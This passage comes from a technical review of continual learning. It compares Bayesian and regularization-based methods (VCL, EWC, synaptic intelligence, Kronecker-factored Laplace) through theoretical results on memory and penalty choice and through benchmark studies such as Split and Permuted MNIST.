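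Whether a particular approximation forgets in this sense has to be checked, which is easy for a mean-field Gaussian in the two-weight model from the previous section. Under the prior, the difference between the weights has a variance of 2, and observing their sum gives no information about it. Exact updating therefore leaves the variance at 2, but the mean-field update cuts it to 2/101, or about 0.02, without moving the mean, so the learner becomes confident about something it has no data on. *Forgetting is Everywhere* also demonstrates a violation for a diagonal variational Gaussian in a small linear regression. The conclusion is right for some common approximations, but the theorem does not determine how large $\Gamma_k$ will be for a given projection error.

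### Limits on memory

Exact updating also needs enough memory to hold the posterior. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) ask what an optimal algorithm would have to store and compute. For each task, a criterion such as "error below a threshold" defines a set of acceptable weight settings. An algorithm is optimal if its weights always lie in the intersection of the sets for all tasks seen so far, for every sequence of tasks from a permitted collection. This requirement is stricter than that of joint training, which may accept a poor result on one task to do better on the others.

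Two weight settings are equivalent if every permitted task accepts both or rejects both. An algorithm has perfect memory if it can reconstruct, from what it has stored, at least one member of every equivalence class that all past tasks accept. An optimal algorithm needs perfect memory because the next task might accept only one of these classes, and if the algorithm cannot reconstruct a member of that class, it has no way to find the answer. The theorem assumes that the permitted tasks, alone or in combination, are varied enough to single out any class in this way. It also assumes that the reconstructed candidates are all acceptable and that new tasks only remove candidates.

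For an approximate posterior, this requirement resembles He and Lin's condition that the log ratio be small everywhere. A single Gaussian cannot describe an acceptable region of arbitrary shape.

The hardness result uses the fact that finding a point in an intersection is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this is NP-hard when the acceptable sets include all polytopes (regions with flat faces), which would mean that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their example, linear regression with a cap on each absolute error, is not convincing, because if the algorithm keeps the old inequalities, finding a common point is a linear programme, which is solvable in polynomial time. Any hardness would have to come from how the algorithm stores the sets, or from models with more complicated sets, such as neural networks.

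Knoblauch and colleagues also use their results to explain why methods that replay old data tend to beat penalties. The theorems don't distinguish between the two approaches, because a small store of examples also falls short of perfect memory. But they also argue that choosing a penalty means assuming a shape for the overlap between old and new solutions, and that the real overlap often has a different shape.

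Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, put a number on the memory. Their learner sees $k$ tasks once each, and some rule in a known class labels all of them correctly. The class has VC dimension $d$ (the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way), and each data point takes $b$ bits to store. The learner must end with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every task, with probability 0.99. For some classes, this takes at least on the order of

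$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}\ \text{bits},$$

even if the learner may output a function from outside the class. In the hard sequences, the early tasks contain only positive examples. The last task then adds many negative examples that surround the positives of one earlier task. Until then the learner can't tell which positives it will need, so it has to remember them all.

A mean-field Gaussian stores two numbers per weight regardless of the number of tasks, so it cannot meet the error target on a long enough sequence of this kind, even with a better projection into the same family. Revisiting old tasks would help. Chen and colleagues show that with $c$ passes over the sequence, about $(k/\varepsilon)^{2/c}\,d\,b$ bits are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

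These worst-case bounds do not apply to linear regression with Gaussian noise, because its exact posterior can be stored as a mean and a precision matrix.

### The price of a wrong penalty in linear regression

In *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations*, Heckel (2021) formally states when training task by task gives the same result as training on all the data together. For models that are linear in their weights, this happens with squared error, the exact curvature of all the old tasks and a penalty strength of 1. The curvature is the covariance matrix of the inputs, up to scale, so theorists can replace it with an approximation that takes less memory or computation and calculate how much worse the result is.

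The cheapest replacement is an isotropic penalty, $\mu\|w-w^{(1)}\|^2$, which keeps the old weights $w^{(1)}$ and none of the curvature. Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, study it for two tasks with $n$ examples each, fixed inputs, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the same true weights. They assume that the two covariance matrices commute. The matrices then share eigenvectors, which makes it possible to treat each direction separately. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the variances of the inputs along direction $i$ in the first and second task. The expected rise in the first task's error is

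$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i>0}\frac{b_i\,(a_i-b_i-2\mu)}{(b_i+\mu)^2}.$$

Joint training has a total excess error of only $\sigma^2/n$ for each direction that appears in the data. With no penalty, each term in the sum becomes $a_i/b_i-1$ (for $b_i>0$), so forgetting is severe when the first task relies on a direction along which the second task's data hardly vary. A larger $\mu$ reduces forgetting, but also limits how far the weights can move in directions where the first task taught the model little.

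Sometimes no value of $\mu$ works. In one of their examples, the variances along two directions are $1$ and $n^{-2}$ in the first task and $n^{-1}$ in both directions in the second. The first direction needs a strong penalty and the second a weak one. With $\sigma^2=1$ and large $n$, their formulas give these excess errors:

| Penalty | On the old task | On the new task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
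| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Isotropic, $\mu=1/n$ (the best value) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Isotropic, $\mu=10/n$ | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Exact curvature of the old task | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

More data doesn't help the isotropic penalty here, although joint training's error falls to zero. Li and colleagues conjectured that a penalty using the Hessian would solve such problems.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, work out the best quadratic penalty for any number of tasks, again with fixed inputs, commuting covariances and shared true weights. Let $e_t$ be the expected squared error of the weights along one direction after task $t$. The task has $n_t$ examples with variance $\gamma_t$ in that direction, and the penalty there has strength $\lambda_t$. Their recursion simplifies to

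$$e_t=\frac{\lambda_t^2\,e_{t-1}+\gamma_t\,\sigma^2/n_t}{(\lambda_t+\gamma_t)^2}.$$

A strong penalty preserves the old error, and a weak one lets in noise from the new data. The best choice and the resulting error are

$$\lambda_t=\frac{1}{n_t}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{e_0}+\sum_{s<t}n_s\gamma_s\Big),\qquad e_t=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2/e_0+\sum_{s\le t}n_s\gamma_s},$$

where $e_0$ is the squared true weight along that direction. Joint training gives the same error without the $\sigma^2/e_0$ term, which plays the part of a prior. Apart from that term, the best penalty matrix is the sum of the old covariance matrices, weighted by sample size. For tasks of equal size this is online EWC with a full matrix in place of the diagonal.

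The recursion also shows how much a wrong penalty strength increases the error. Suppose that all earlier penalties were optimal and the current one is off by a factor of ten. If the new task is as informative about this direction as all the old ones together, the error is 67% above the optimum, whether the penalty is too strong or too weak. By the tenth of ten equally informative tasks, a penalty ten times too strong adds only 9% to the error, while one ten times too weak triples it, because the old data already determine most of the answer. A penalty off by a factor of two adds at most 11% in these cases. Zhao and colleagues prove a related guarantee for whole sequences of tasks. If the penalty stays within a stated tolerance at every task, the error remains within a constant factor of the optimal rate.

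An isotropic penalty can't meet that tolerance in every direction. In some two-task problems, its error exceeds the optimal penalty's by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best strength. In a simulation with 20 tasks, 200 weights and input variances that changed between tasks, the isotropic penalty's error stayed roughly constant, while the general penalty's fell towards the joint-training level. The covariance matrices in the simulation did not commute, so the result doesn't seem to depend on assuming that they do.

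If a penalty uses the same strength in every direction, that strength should at least change over time. When the tasks are equal, the formula for $\lambda_t$ gives a strength proportional to the number of tasks already learned. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) likewise reaches optimal rates by increasing the penalty along the sequence. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* proves that the best fixed strength for an isotropic penalty over $T$ tasks scales as $T/\ln T$. Both results concern how strongly to hold the old weights, but a single strength still can't hold some directions more firmly than others.

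### Keeping part of the curvature

Some penalties keep only $k$ directions of the old curvature, which places them between an isotropic penalty and one that uses the full matrix. Li, Wu and Braverman (2026), in *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, analyse these penalties for two tasks with random inputs and shared true weights. In their simplest setting, each example activates a single feature. The excess error falls as $k$ grows, and the penalty matches joint training once it includes every feature with probability at least $1/n$ in the first task. Rarer features appear less than once on average in $n$ examples, so the first task provides little information about them to protect.

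Below that threshold, the excess error can fail to vanish as $n$ grows. This happens with any penalty of rank $k$ when the first task uses $k+1$ features equally often and each has a probability of $1/n$ in the second. The penalty leaves at least one direction unprotected, and the second task re-estimates it from about one example. A low-rank approximation is therefore safe when a few directions hold nearly all the old task's curvature, but not when the curvature is spread evenly.

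Heckel's method compresses the curvature differently. It stores $s$ random combinations of the gradients of the old predictions, called a sketch. For two regression tasks with $d$ weights, standard Gaussian inputs and true weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the distance from the best compromise is at most of order

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac dn}+\sqrt{\frac ds}\right)\big(\|\theta_A\|+\|\theta_B\|+\sigma\big).$$

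The $\sqrt{d/n}$ term comes from finite data and affects joint training too. The $\sqrt{d/s}$ term comes from the sketch, and halving this term takes four times the memory. Heckel adds that these errors compound over longer sequences.

A poor diagonal approximation of the curvature does not always cause forgetting. Heckel considers two classification tasks, each with two Gaussian clusters centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and assumes unlimited data. If all entries of both tasks' centres have the same magnitude and the centres have a non-negative inner product, EWC with a suitable penalty strength finds the optimal classifier, even though the diagonal may approximate the curvature poorly. The diagonal is constant in this case, so the penalty is isotropic, and adjusting its strength is enough to mix the two tasks' solutions in the right proportion. For other centres, in three or more dimensions,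 EWC's error rate is at least 1.5 times the optimum at every strength. Success on one family of tasks therefore doesn't show that the curvature estimate was good.

The regression results don't capture part of this problem because of their commuting assumption. When tasks share eigenvectors, a penalty can treat each direction independently and still be optimal. The two-weight example violates this assumption, so the closed-form errors above don't apply to it. The full matrix still reproduces joint training there.

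### From linear models to deep networks

Heckel extends the sketching result to two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width. The error bound equals the bound for joint training plus terms that shrink as $1/\sqrt{s}$. Such networks behave almost linearly in their weights, so the curvature measured after the first task remains valid during the second. The linear theory therefore covers the error from storing too simple a matrix, but not the error from outdated curvature, which can arise in networks of ordinary width. We can't use it to predict whether a more detailed Hessian, measured at the old weights, will protect the old task once training has moved far from those weights.

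The regression theorems for general penalties also assume that one set of true weights fits every task. Zhao and colleagues expect an extra error term if the true weights differ slightly between tasks, and say that continual learning might not work at all if the weights differ greatly. Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, still describe the theory as in its infancy. Their guarantees cover nonlinear regression under an explicit assumption about how the tasks depend on one another.

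Worst-case bounds establish that some sequences defeat any learner with too little memory, but they give no reason to think that sequences of digits or photographs are among them. A Gaussian approximation that would fail on Chen and colleagues' construction may lose very little on Split MNIST, and only an experiment can measure how much.

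## Benchmark comparisons and what they can show

When Nguyen and colleagues introduced VCL, they compared it, without its coreset, with EWC, synaptic intelligence and a diagonal Laplace approximation. They used Permuted MNIST, Split MNIST and Split notMNIST, which is built the same way as Split MNIST but from 400,000 images of the letters A to J in different fonts. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over all tasks.

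| Benchmark | Network | VCL | EWC | Synaptic intelligence | Diagonal Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | Single-head, 2 layers of 100 units | 90 | 84 | 86 | 82 |
| Split MNIST, 5 tasks | Multi-head, 2 layers of 256 units | 97.0 | 63.1 | 98.9 | 61.2 |
| Split notMNIST, 5 tasks | Multi-head, 4 layers of 150 units | 92 | 71 | 94 | 63 |

It was natural to conclude that better posterior approximations reduce forgetting. VCL beat both Laplace-type methods on all three benchmarks, even though their multiplier $\lambda$ was tuned and VCL had none to tune. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that variational inference is generally thought to give better uncertainty estimates than Laplace's method, and argued that these estimates are critical for continual learning.

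Synaptic intelligence doesn't fit this account, because it beat VCL on both split benchmarks without trying to approximate a posterior. It bases its penalty on what happened during training. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, write the importance of weight $i$ after one task as

$$\Omega_i=\frac{\sum_s\big(\theta_i[s]-\theta_i[s-1]\big)\left(-\frac{\partial\mathcal L[s]}{\partial\theta_i}\right)}{\Delta_i^2+\xi},$$

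where $s$ counts training steps, $\Delta_i$ is the weight's total movement and $\xi$ is a small constant. The numerator estimates how much that weight's movement lowered the loss. The penalty on the next task is $\Omega_i$ times the squared change in the weight. If the loss is a separate quadratic in each weight, with curvature $h_i$, and training goes to the minimum in small steps, the numerator is $\tfrac12h_i\Delta_i^2$. Leaving $\xi$ aside, the penalty is then exactly the diagonal Laplace one. So synaptic intelligence may be a decent curvature estimate by accident, but its success still shows that a method can do well here without fitting a distribution.

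VCL and diagonal Laplace also differ by 36 points on Split MNIST, which is odd because both store a Gaussian with independent weights. In linear regression, as in the two-weight example, they store the same Gaussian. Since both methods use the same family of distributions, the difference must come from how each one fits its Gaussian, or from how the models were trained and tuned.

On Permuted MNIST, VCL trained for 100 passes through each task's data and the other methods for 20. A later study raised VCL's accuracy from 90% to 93%, mainly by training it for longer. EWC estimated its Fisher information from 600 images per task on Permuted MNIST and 200 on Split MNIST. On Split notMNIST, the best $\lambda$ for EWC was 10,000, the largest value tried, so a larger one might have done better.

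### Network size and the low EWC score

*Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) collects results on Permuted MNIST from many papers. For ten tasks and two hidden layers they include:

| Method | 100 units per layer | 2,000 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 84% | 97% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 86% | 97% |
| VCL, original run | 90% | – |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 96% | – |

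EWC gains 13 points between the two columns, about twice VCL's lead over it. Comparing EWC's published 97% with VCL's 90% would therefore reverse their order for networks of equal size. Nguyen and colleagues ran all four methods on the same small network, so size does not explain their result. But network size does limit how far the result extends, because joint training of the small network also reaches only 97%, and on large networks the methods can differ very little in accuracy. The same study concludes that Permuted MNIST mainly tests model capacity, and recommends small networks and at least ten tasks.

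The Kronecker-factored entry best supports the idea that better posteriors help, because the method keeps correlations that VCL drops. However, it comes from a different paper with different training, and its value is an estimate read from a graph.

Later studies have reported much higher accuracy for EWC on Split MNIST than the original 63.1%. Van de Ven and Tolias ran the multi-head version 20 times with two layers of 400 units and got 98.6% for EWC, 99.1% for online EWC and 99.1% for synaptic intelligence. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) got 97.7% for EWC in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*. Loo and colleagues compared VCL and online EWC directly and got 92.4% for VCL and 94.0% for online EWC. The difference was within the error bars, but its direction was the reverse of the original result.

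The cause of the original failure is less clear. Van de Ven and Tolias attribute it to the search for $\lambda$. Telling two digits apart is easy, so the gradients and the Fisher information are tiny by the end of each task. Their best values of $\lambda$ were several orders of magnitude larger than the usual ones. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a well-fitted example contributes almost nothing to the penalty. Synaptic intelligence may have done well from the start because it counts the large gradients from early in training.

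But Nguyen and colleagues found that performance hardly changed for values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 10,000, a range that includes 4,000, the best value Ahn and colleagues found for EWC. These values may not be comparable, because van de Ven found that the best $\lambda$ can change by orders of magnitude depending on how the Fisher information is computed. Even so, EWC with too weak a penalty should do no worse than plain sequential training, which scored 87.2% for van de Ven and Tolias and 93.5% for Hsu and colleagues. A score of 63.1% therefore suggests that something else was also wrong. The initialisation of the output heads may be responsible, because Hsu and colleagues found that it has a large effect on such methods, but none of these studies isolates the cause.

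The corrected scores differ little between methods. In the runs of Hsu and colleagues, replacing the Adam optimiser with stochastic gradient descent raised unprotected training to 98.0%, slightly above EWC. A uniform penalty, which holds every weight equally, reached 98.2%. On Permuted MNIST with a single head and 1,000 units per layer, the uniform penalty and EWC tied at 91%. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found that a uniform penalty failed on that benchmark, so the advantage of the Fisher information there seems to depend on the setup. Melo and colleagues also found that every method scored near the maximum on multi-head Split MNIST, with variational methods at 97% to 98%, and built a harder version.

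### Separate heads and shuffled pixels

*Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, also by Farquhar and Gal, argues that the standard benchmarks make methods that rely on a stored prior look better than they are. Suppose a network has learned all the digits up to 7 and now sees a 1. With a single head, it may answer 7, which it saw more recently. With separate heads, the task label restricts the answer to 0 or 1, so the network gets it right even though it would have chosen 7 from all the digits it has learned.

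The paper tests this directly by training single-headed networks, then masking every output at test time except the two for the correct task. All the methods succeed with the mask, including VCL and EWC, which fail without it. Training is the same in both cases, so the networks must still have been able to separate the digits within each old pair. They had lost the ability to compare digits from different tasks.

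Farquhar's thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues that a multi-head test requires only good predictions given the task label, which a network can make without a correct posterior over its weights. The thesis also argues that separate heads invalidate the Bayesian recursion, but this argument is weaker because the recursion holds if $\theta$ includes every head, as it does in VCL.

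The objection to Permuted MNIST is that the network starts each new task with uncertain predictions, because shuffled images look like nothing it was trained on. An unshuffled new digit resembles an old one, so the network confidently gives it the wrong label. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* measured this by training on one task and recording the average entropy of the predictions early in the next, where higher entropy means less confidence. The entropy was 0.453 after a pixel shuffle and 0.003 when the second task consisted of the other five digits.

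Confident errors should produce large gradients on the new data, while the penalty's gradient is zero at the old mean and grows only as the weights move away. The network can therefore leave the region where the Gaussian was accurate before the penalty has much effect. Across 100 runs, the gradients in the last layer were much larger with new digits than with shuffled pixels, both in absolute terms and relative to the penalty. Confidence probably isn't the whole explanation, because it makes little difference to the gradient on the correct output's score for a single image. That gradient is the correct digit's predicted probability minus one, which is −0.9 if the network gives all ten digits equal probability and about −1 if it confidently predicts the wrong one.

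The paper multiplied VCL's prior term by 10, 100 and 1,000 on single-head Split MNIST, and also tried raising it only in the first few passes. Neither change improved accuracy significantly, though a larger multiplier should have helped if the only problem were that the penalty started too small. The paper infers that the penalty's gradient has the wrong direction as well as the wrong size. An error in the shape of the posterior would produce such a gradient.

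### What the single-head failures imply

As a replacement, *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* proposes benchmarks with five properties: new tasks resemble old ones, all tasks share an output head, the network gets no task label at test time, it can't freely retrain on old tasks, and there are more than two tasks. The simplest benchmark that meets all five criteria is the class-incremental version of Split MNIST, which uses a single head with ten outputs.

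VCL and EWC both forgot the old tasks completely, and their remaining accuracy came from the last pair. The paper shows most of its results as graphs, but van de Ven and Tolias report 20.0% accuracy for both EWC and synaptic intelligence in the same scenario, about the same as plain training. Kessler and colleagues likewise found that single-head VCL barely beat plain training. Storing just one example per class outperformed every penalty that van de Ven and Tolias tried.

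In *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal separate the contributions of the stored posterior and the stored data. They ran VCL with a coreset of 40 images per task, then repeated the run using the original prior instead of the accumulated posterior at every task. Accuracy was the same, so in this test the posterior added nothing beyond the 40 images. They conclude that the approximations used for continual learning are insufficient.

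Their comparison with variational generative replay supports this conclusion. That method uses the same kind of mean-field network as VCL, but it returns to the original prior for each task and trains on both the new data and generated images of the old digits. It reached about 96% accuracy. A mean-field Gaussian can therefore describe weights that solve all five tasks, as it could in the two-weight example, but VCL does not reach such a solution when its only record of the old data is the previous Gaussian. Farquhar and Gal also measured each model's uncertainty on every task. After four tasks, VCL's uncertainty was almost as high on the second task, which it had trained on, as on the fifth, which it had not. The replay method's uncertainty clearly distinguished old tasks from new ones.

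At least part of the single-head failure has a competing explanation. While a ten-output network trains on 8s and 9s, every example pushes the other eight outputs down, and no old examples push them back up. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* (2018) tested a "labels trick" that trains only the output heads of the classes in the current task, though the network still chooses among all ten digits at test time.

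| Method | All seen outputs trained | Current task's outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, Adam | 19.7% | 37.5% |
| Plain training, gradient descent | 19.5% | 52.7% |
| EWC | 19.8% | 38.0% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 19.7% | 58.4% |

The trick raised accuracy by 18 to 39 points without improving any approximation to the posterior. EWC's 38.0% is almost the same as the result of plain training with Adam, the optimiser in the setup the experiment followed, so EWC's penalty still had almost no effect.

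An exact posterior would contain the old tasks' loss and would resist the downward push on their outputs, so this doesn't refute Farquhar and Gal. But a score of 20% is little help in judging how wrong the posterior is, because a modest error concentrated in the output layer could produce it. The domain-incremental version of Split MNIST avoids this problem, because every task uses the same two outputs equally often. On that version, van de Ven and Tolias found accuracies of 64.0% for EWC and 65.4% for synaptic intelligence, against 59.2% for plain training and 98.4% for joint training. These results are better evidence that the penalties approximate the old loss poorly in the shared layers as well. It is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the approximation, because Kessler and colleagues still saw forgetting with near-exact inference.

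### From rankings to posterior accuracy

The task label arguably helps every method equally, so a multi-head benchmark should still rank approximations correctly if it is hard enough. Some results support this. Van de Ven compared five ways of computing EWC's Fisher information, with everything else fixed and $\lambda$ tuned for each. On multi-head Split MNIST, all five scored about 99%. On multi-head Split CIFAR-10, the exact computation reached 84.9% and the empirical Fisher 83.3%. With standard errors of about 0.7 points on each, the gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Hsu and colleagues built a sequence of 78 two-class tasks from five datasets, on which the penalties clearly mattered. Online EWC finished at 82.1%, compared with 58.1% for plain training with the same optimiser.

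Multi-head tests can rank methods, but the ranking may not follow posterior accuracy. In the 78-task sequence, online EWC beat synaptic intelligence by 1.5 points, while online EWC's own score differed by 21 points between its best and worst penalty strengths. Tuning can also hide large errors. On Split MNIST, van de Ven's exact and batched Fisher estimates needed multipliers that differed by orders of magnitude, yet both reached 99.1%. If the estimates are read literally as precisions, they can't both be right. Van de Ven and Tolias add that the usual search for $\lambda$ evaluates each candidate on all the tasks, which gives the method information a continual learner shouldn't have.

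VCL and EWC also differ in ways unrelated to how well they describe the old data. For instance, VCL averages its predictions over many draws of the weights, while EWC predicts from a single setting. Comparing the two can show which method as a whole worked better with the network and amount of training tested, but not which had the more accurate posterior. It can also show that a method is inadequate, as the single-head tests did for every penalty they included. None of these benchmark studies measured the distance between a stored distribution and the true one. Attributing a gain to the posterior requires runs that differ only in the approximation, with the same network, optimiser, training time and amount of tuning.

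## Experiments that change the curvature estimate in Laplace methods

In Laplace methods, the penalty depends on the old data through a centre and a curvature matrix, so an experimenter can fairly easily change the curvature estimate while keeping the same network, loss and training data. Ritter and colleagues replaced the diagonal matrix of EWC with one that includes correlations between weights. Others kept the diagonal matrix but computed it differently.

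### Kronecker-factored curvature

Take a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs. It multiplies its input vector $a$ by an $m\times n$ weight matrix $W$ to get the pre-activations $h=Wa$, then applies a nonlinear function to each of them. Because $h$ is linear in $W$, the second derivatives of the loss $\ell$ on a single example split into two parts:

$$\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial W_{ij}\,\partial W_{kl}}=a_j\,a_l\;\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_k}.$$

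Let $\mathcal H$ be the $m\times m$ matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pre-activations. The curvature for the whole layer is then $aa^\top\otimes\mathcal H$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the second matrix.

This is exact for one example. Over a dataset, the curvature is an average of such products, and the average generally doesn't factor. Martens and Grosse, who developed the approximation in 2015 to speed up training, replaced the average of the products with the product of the averages:

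$$\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes\mathcal H\big]\;\approx\;Q\otimes\bar{\mathcal H},\qquad Q=\mathbb E[aa^\top],\quad \bar{\mathcal H}=\mathbb E[\mathcal H].$$

$Q$ is the uncentered covariance of the layer's inputs. Ritter and colleagues use the Fisher information in place of the Hessian, so the second factor is $\mathbb E[\delta\delta^\top]$, where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pre-activations (*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, 2026).

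A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so its full curvature block has 100 million entries. The two factors have 20,000 between them, only twice as many as the diagonal. The penalty for changing the layer's weights by $\Delta W$ is also cheap to compute. Per old example, it is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta W^\top\,\bar{\mathcal H}\,\Delta W\,Q\big)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_a\big[(\Delta W a)^\top\bar{\mathcal H}\,(\Delta W a)\big].$$

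The vector $\Delta W a$ is the change in the pre-activations for input $a$. If several weights change in a way that cancels out on the old inputs, the penalty is zero. The diagonal Gaussian could not represent this cancellation in the two-weight example. The model in that example is a single layer with one output, and its first task has the input $(1,1)$, so the Kronecker-factored curvature is exact.

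The approximation ignores any interaction between layers. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, doubling all the weights into a hidden unit and halving all those out of it does not change the predictions. Both changes still increase a penalty that treats layers as independent. The approximation also ignores any association between the inputs and the curvature. Suppose an input is 1 on half the examples, all of which have zero curvature, and 0 on the other half, which have a curvature of 1. The true average curvature for its weight is 0, but the factored estimate is 1/4.

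A sum of Kronecker products is not generally a Kronecker product, so keeping the exact running total requires storing a pair of factors for every task, which becomes a problem in long sequences.

### Fifty permuted MNIST tasks

Ritter and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 50 permuted MNIST tasks in a row. They chose a small network because limited capacity makes the sequence harder. They compared three ways of updating the penalty. Online Laplace keeps a single penalty centred on the latest weights, and per-task Laplace adds a separate penalty for every task, as the original EWC does. Approximate Laplace also keeps a single penalty, but recomputes the curvature of every old task at the latest weights, which requires the old data between tasks. They ran each with both diagonal and Kronecker-factored curvature, and for each method they selected the optimiser,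 $\lambda$ and learning-rate decay with the best validation results.

The curvature estimate affected accuracy far more than the update rule did. With Kronecker factors, average accuracy over the 50 tasks stayed above 90%, almost as high as for a network trained jointly on all the data, while the diagonal versions did substantially worse. Recomputing the old curvature made no significant difference.

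That last result suggests that old curvature measurements cause little of the forgetting on this benchmark, but it doesn't rule them out as a cause. Approximate Laplace updates the curvature only between tasks, so the estimate can become wrong while the network trains on the next one. The penalty also remains centred on the latest weights, which are not exactly a minimum of the old tasks' true loss.

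They then varied $\lambda$ for online Laplace, multiplying each new task's Hessian by it before adding it to the total, $\Lambda_{t+1}=\Lambda_t+\lambda H_{t+1}$, because a multiplier on the whole penalty would compound from task to task. At $\lambda=1$, the value that Bayes' rule gives, the network learned the newest task well but gradually forgot the first, though more slowly with Kronecker factors than with a diagonal approximation. At $\lambda=100$, it remembered the first task but could not learn new ones well. The best validation result came at $\lambda=3$, where the Kronecker-factored version did about equally well on the first and newest tasks. No value gave the diagonal version a comparable balance, and at all three values it was less accurate than the Kronecker-factored version on the first task, on the newest task and on average.

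Ritter and colleagues argue that a best $\lambda$ above 1 means the stored Gaussian is too wide and underestimates how much the old data constrain the weights. They conclude that even the Kronecker-factored posterior is too wide, but add that the Laplace approximation may simply need more data to estimate the interactions between weights. Huszár expected Laplace's method to err in the opposite direction with finite data. The Gaussian may be too wide because a quadratic fitted where the network is already confident underestimates the loss further away.

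A best $\lambda$ far from 1 suggests that something is wrong, but a value near 1 is poor evidence that the posterior is accurate. In the two-weight example, the $\lambda$ that balanced the two errors was almost exactly 1, although the diagonal posterior was badly wrong. The sweep on permuted MNIST included no value below 1, so it could not have detected a Gaussian that was too narrow.

### Five image datasets and disjoint MNIST

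Ritter and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on five image datasets, one after another: MNIST, notMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and CIFAR-10. Each dataset had its own output layer. The table gives final accuracy averaged over the five datasets.

| Update rule | Diagonal | Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|
| Single penalty (online) | 82.71% | 85.40% |
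| Separate penalty per task | 82.96% | 85.32% |
| Single penalty, curvature recomputed | 82.55% | 85.35% |

Changing the curvature estimate raised the average by 2.4 to 2.8 points, while changing the update rule moved it by at most 0.4 points. Synaptic intelligence scored 77.21%. These figures have no error bars, but the Kronecker factors did better in all three rows.

Only part of the gain can come from reduced forgetting. For the online version, Kronecker factors added 0.7 points on MNIST, 1.4 on notMNIST, 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST, 3.8 on SVHN and 5.3 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 accounts for about two fifths of the total gain, but the network trained on it last and so had no chance to forget it. The diagonal penalty apparently restricted weight changes that would not have harmed the old tasks. Because $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between remembering old tasks and learning new ones, an error in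 the posterior approximation can worsen either.

Disjoint MNIST is a harder test of memory. Its two tasks, the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, share a single layer of ten outputs, so training on each task pushes down the outputs for the other task's digits. Lee and colleagues had reported just over 50% for EWC, about what a network would score if it classified only one task's digits correctly. Ritter and colleagues searched values of the penalty weight $\lambda$ up to a million, lowered the learning rate to keep training stable, and did much better even with a diagonal curvature estimate. Kronecker factors gave a further small improvement and needed a weaker penalty, but did not match the method that Lee and colleagues had proposed.

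### The dispute over separate penalties

The update rules in the table are also relevant to Huszár's objection to EWC's separate penalties. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had noted that two such penalties sum to a single quadratic, but that quadratic has the wrong centre.

An example with a single weight shows how keeping a separate penalty for each task can overweight earlier tasks. Suppose that task A's loss is lowest at 0 and task B's at 3, with equal curvature and no prior. Training on A gives 0, and training on B with a penalty anchored at 0 then gives 1.5, which is the correct compromise. Separate penalties anchored at 0 and 1.5 have their combined minimum at 0.75, as though task A had three times as much data as task B. If a third task with the same curvature also has its lowest loss at 3, training with the separate penalties gives 1.5, but joint training gives 2. A single penalty centred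 at 1.5 with the summed curvature also gives 2.

Separate penalties can be correct if each has the right centre. Huszár gives a formula that subtracts the earlier tasks' contribution from the latest solution. In this example, the formula puts task B's centre at 3. A learner that revisits a dataset can then drop that dataset's penalty and compute a new one. Keeping separate penalties requires storage that grows with the number of tasks.

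Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in 2018 that their penalty is "empirically valid". Ritter and colleagues cite the reply when noting that EWC keeps adding penalties. They compared multiple penalties with a single penalty, using the same $\lambda$ for every task so that later tasks could not receive a larger multiplier to offset the bias. The single penalty retained more accuracy over the 50 permuted MNIST tasks, especially with diagonal curvature. On the five image datasets, the two forms performed about equally well.

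*Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) reports a similarly small difference on 50 handwritten alphabets. It shares three authors with the original EWC paper. After one pass through the sequence, accuracy was 70.0% for online EWC and 67.3% for separate penalties, with standard deviations of 3 to 5 points across task orders. Online EWC stored 446,000 numbers, and the separate penalties stored 11.1 million. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty's centre, because this version of online EWC also multiplied the old curvature by 0.95 at each new task. By the fiftieth alphabet, the first one's curvature had shrunk to 8% of its original value.

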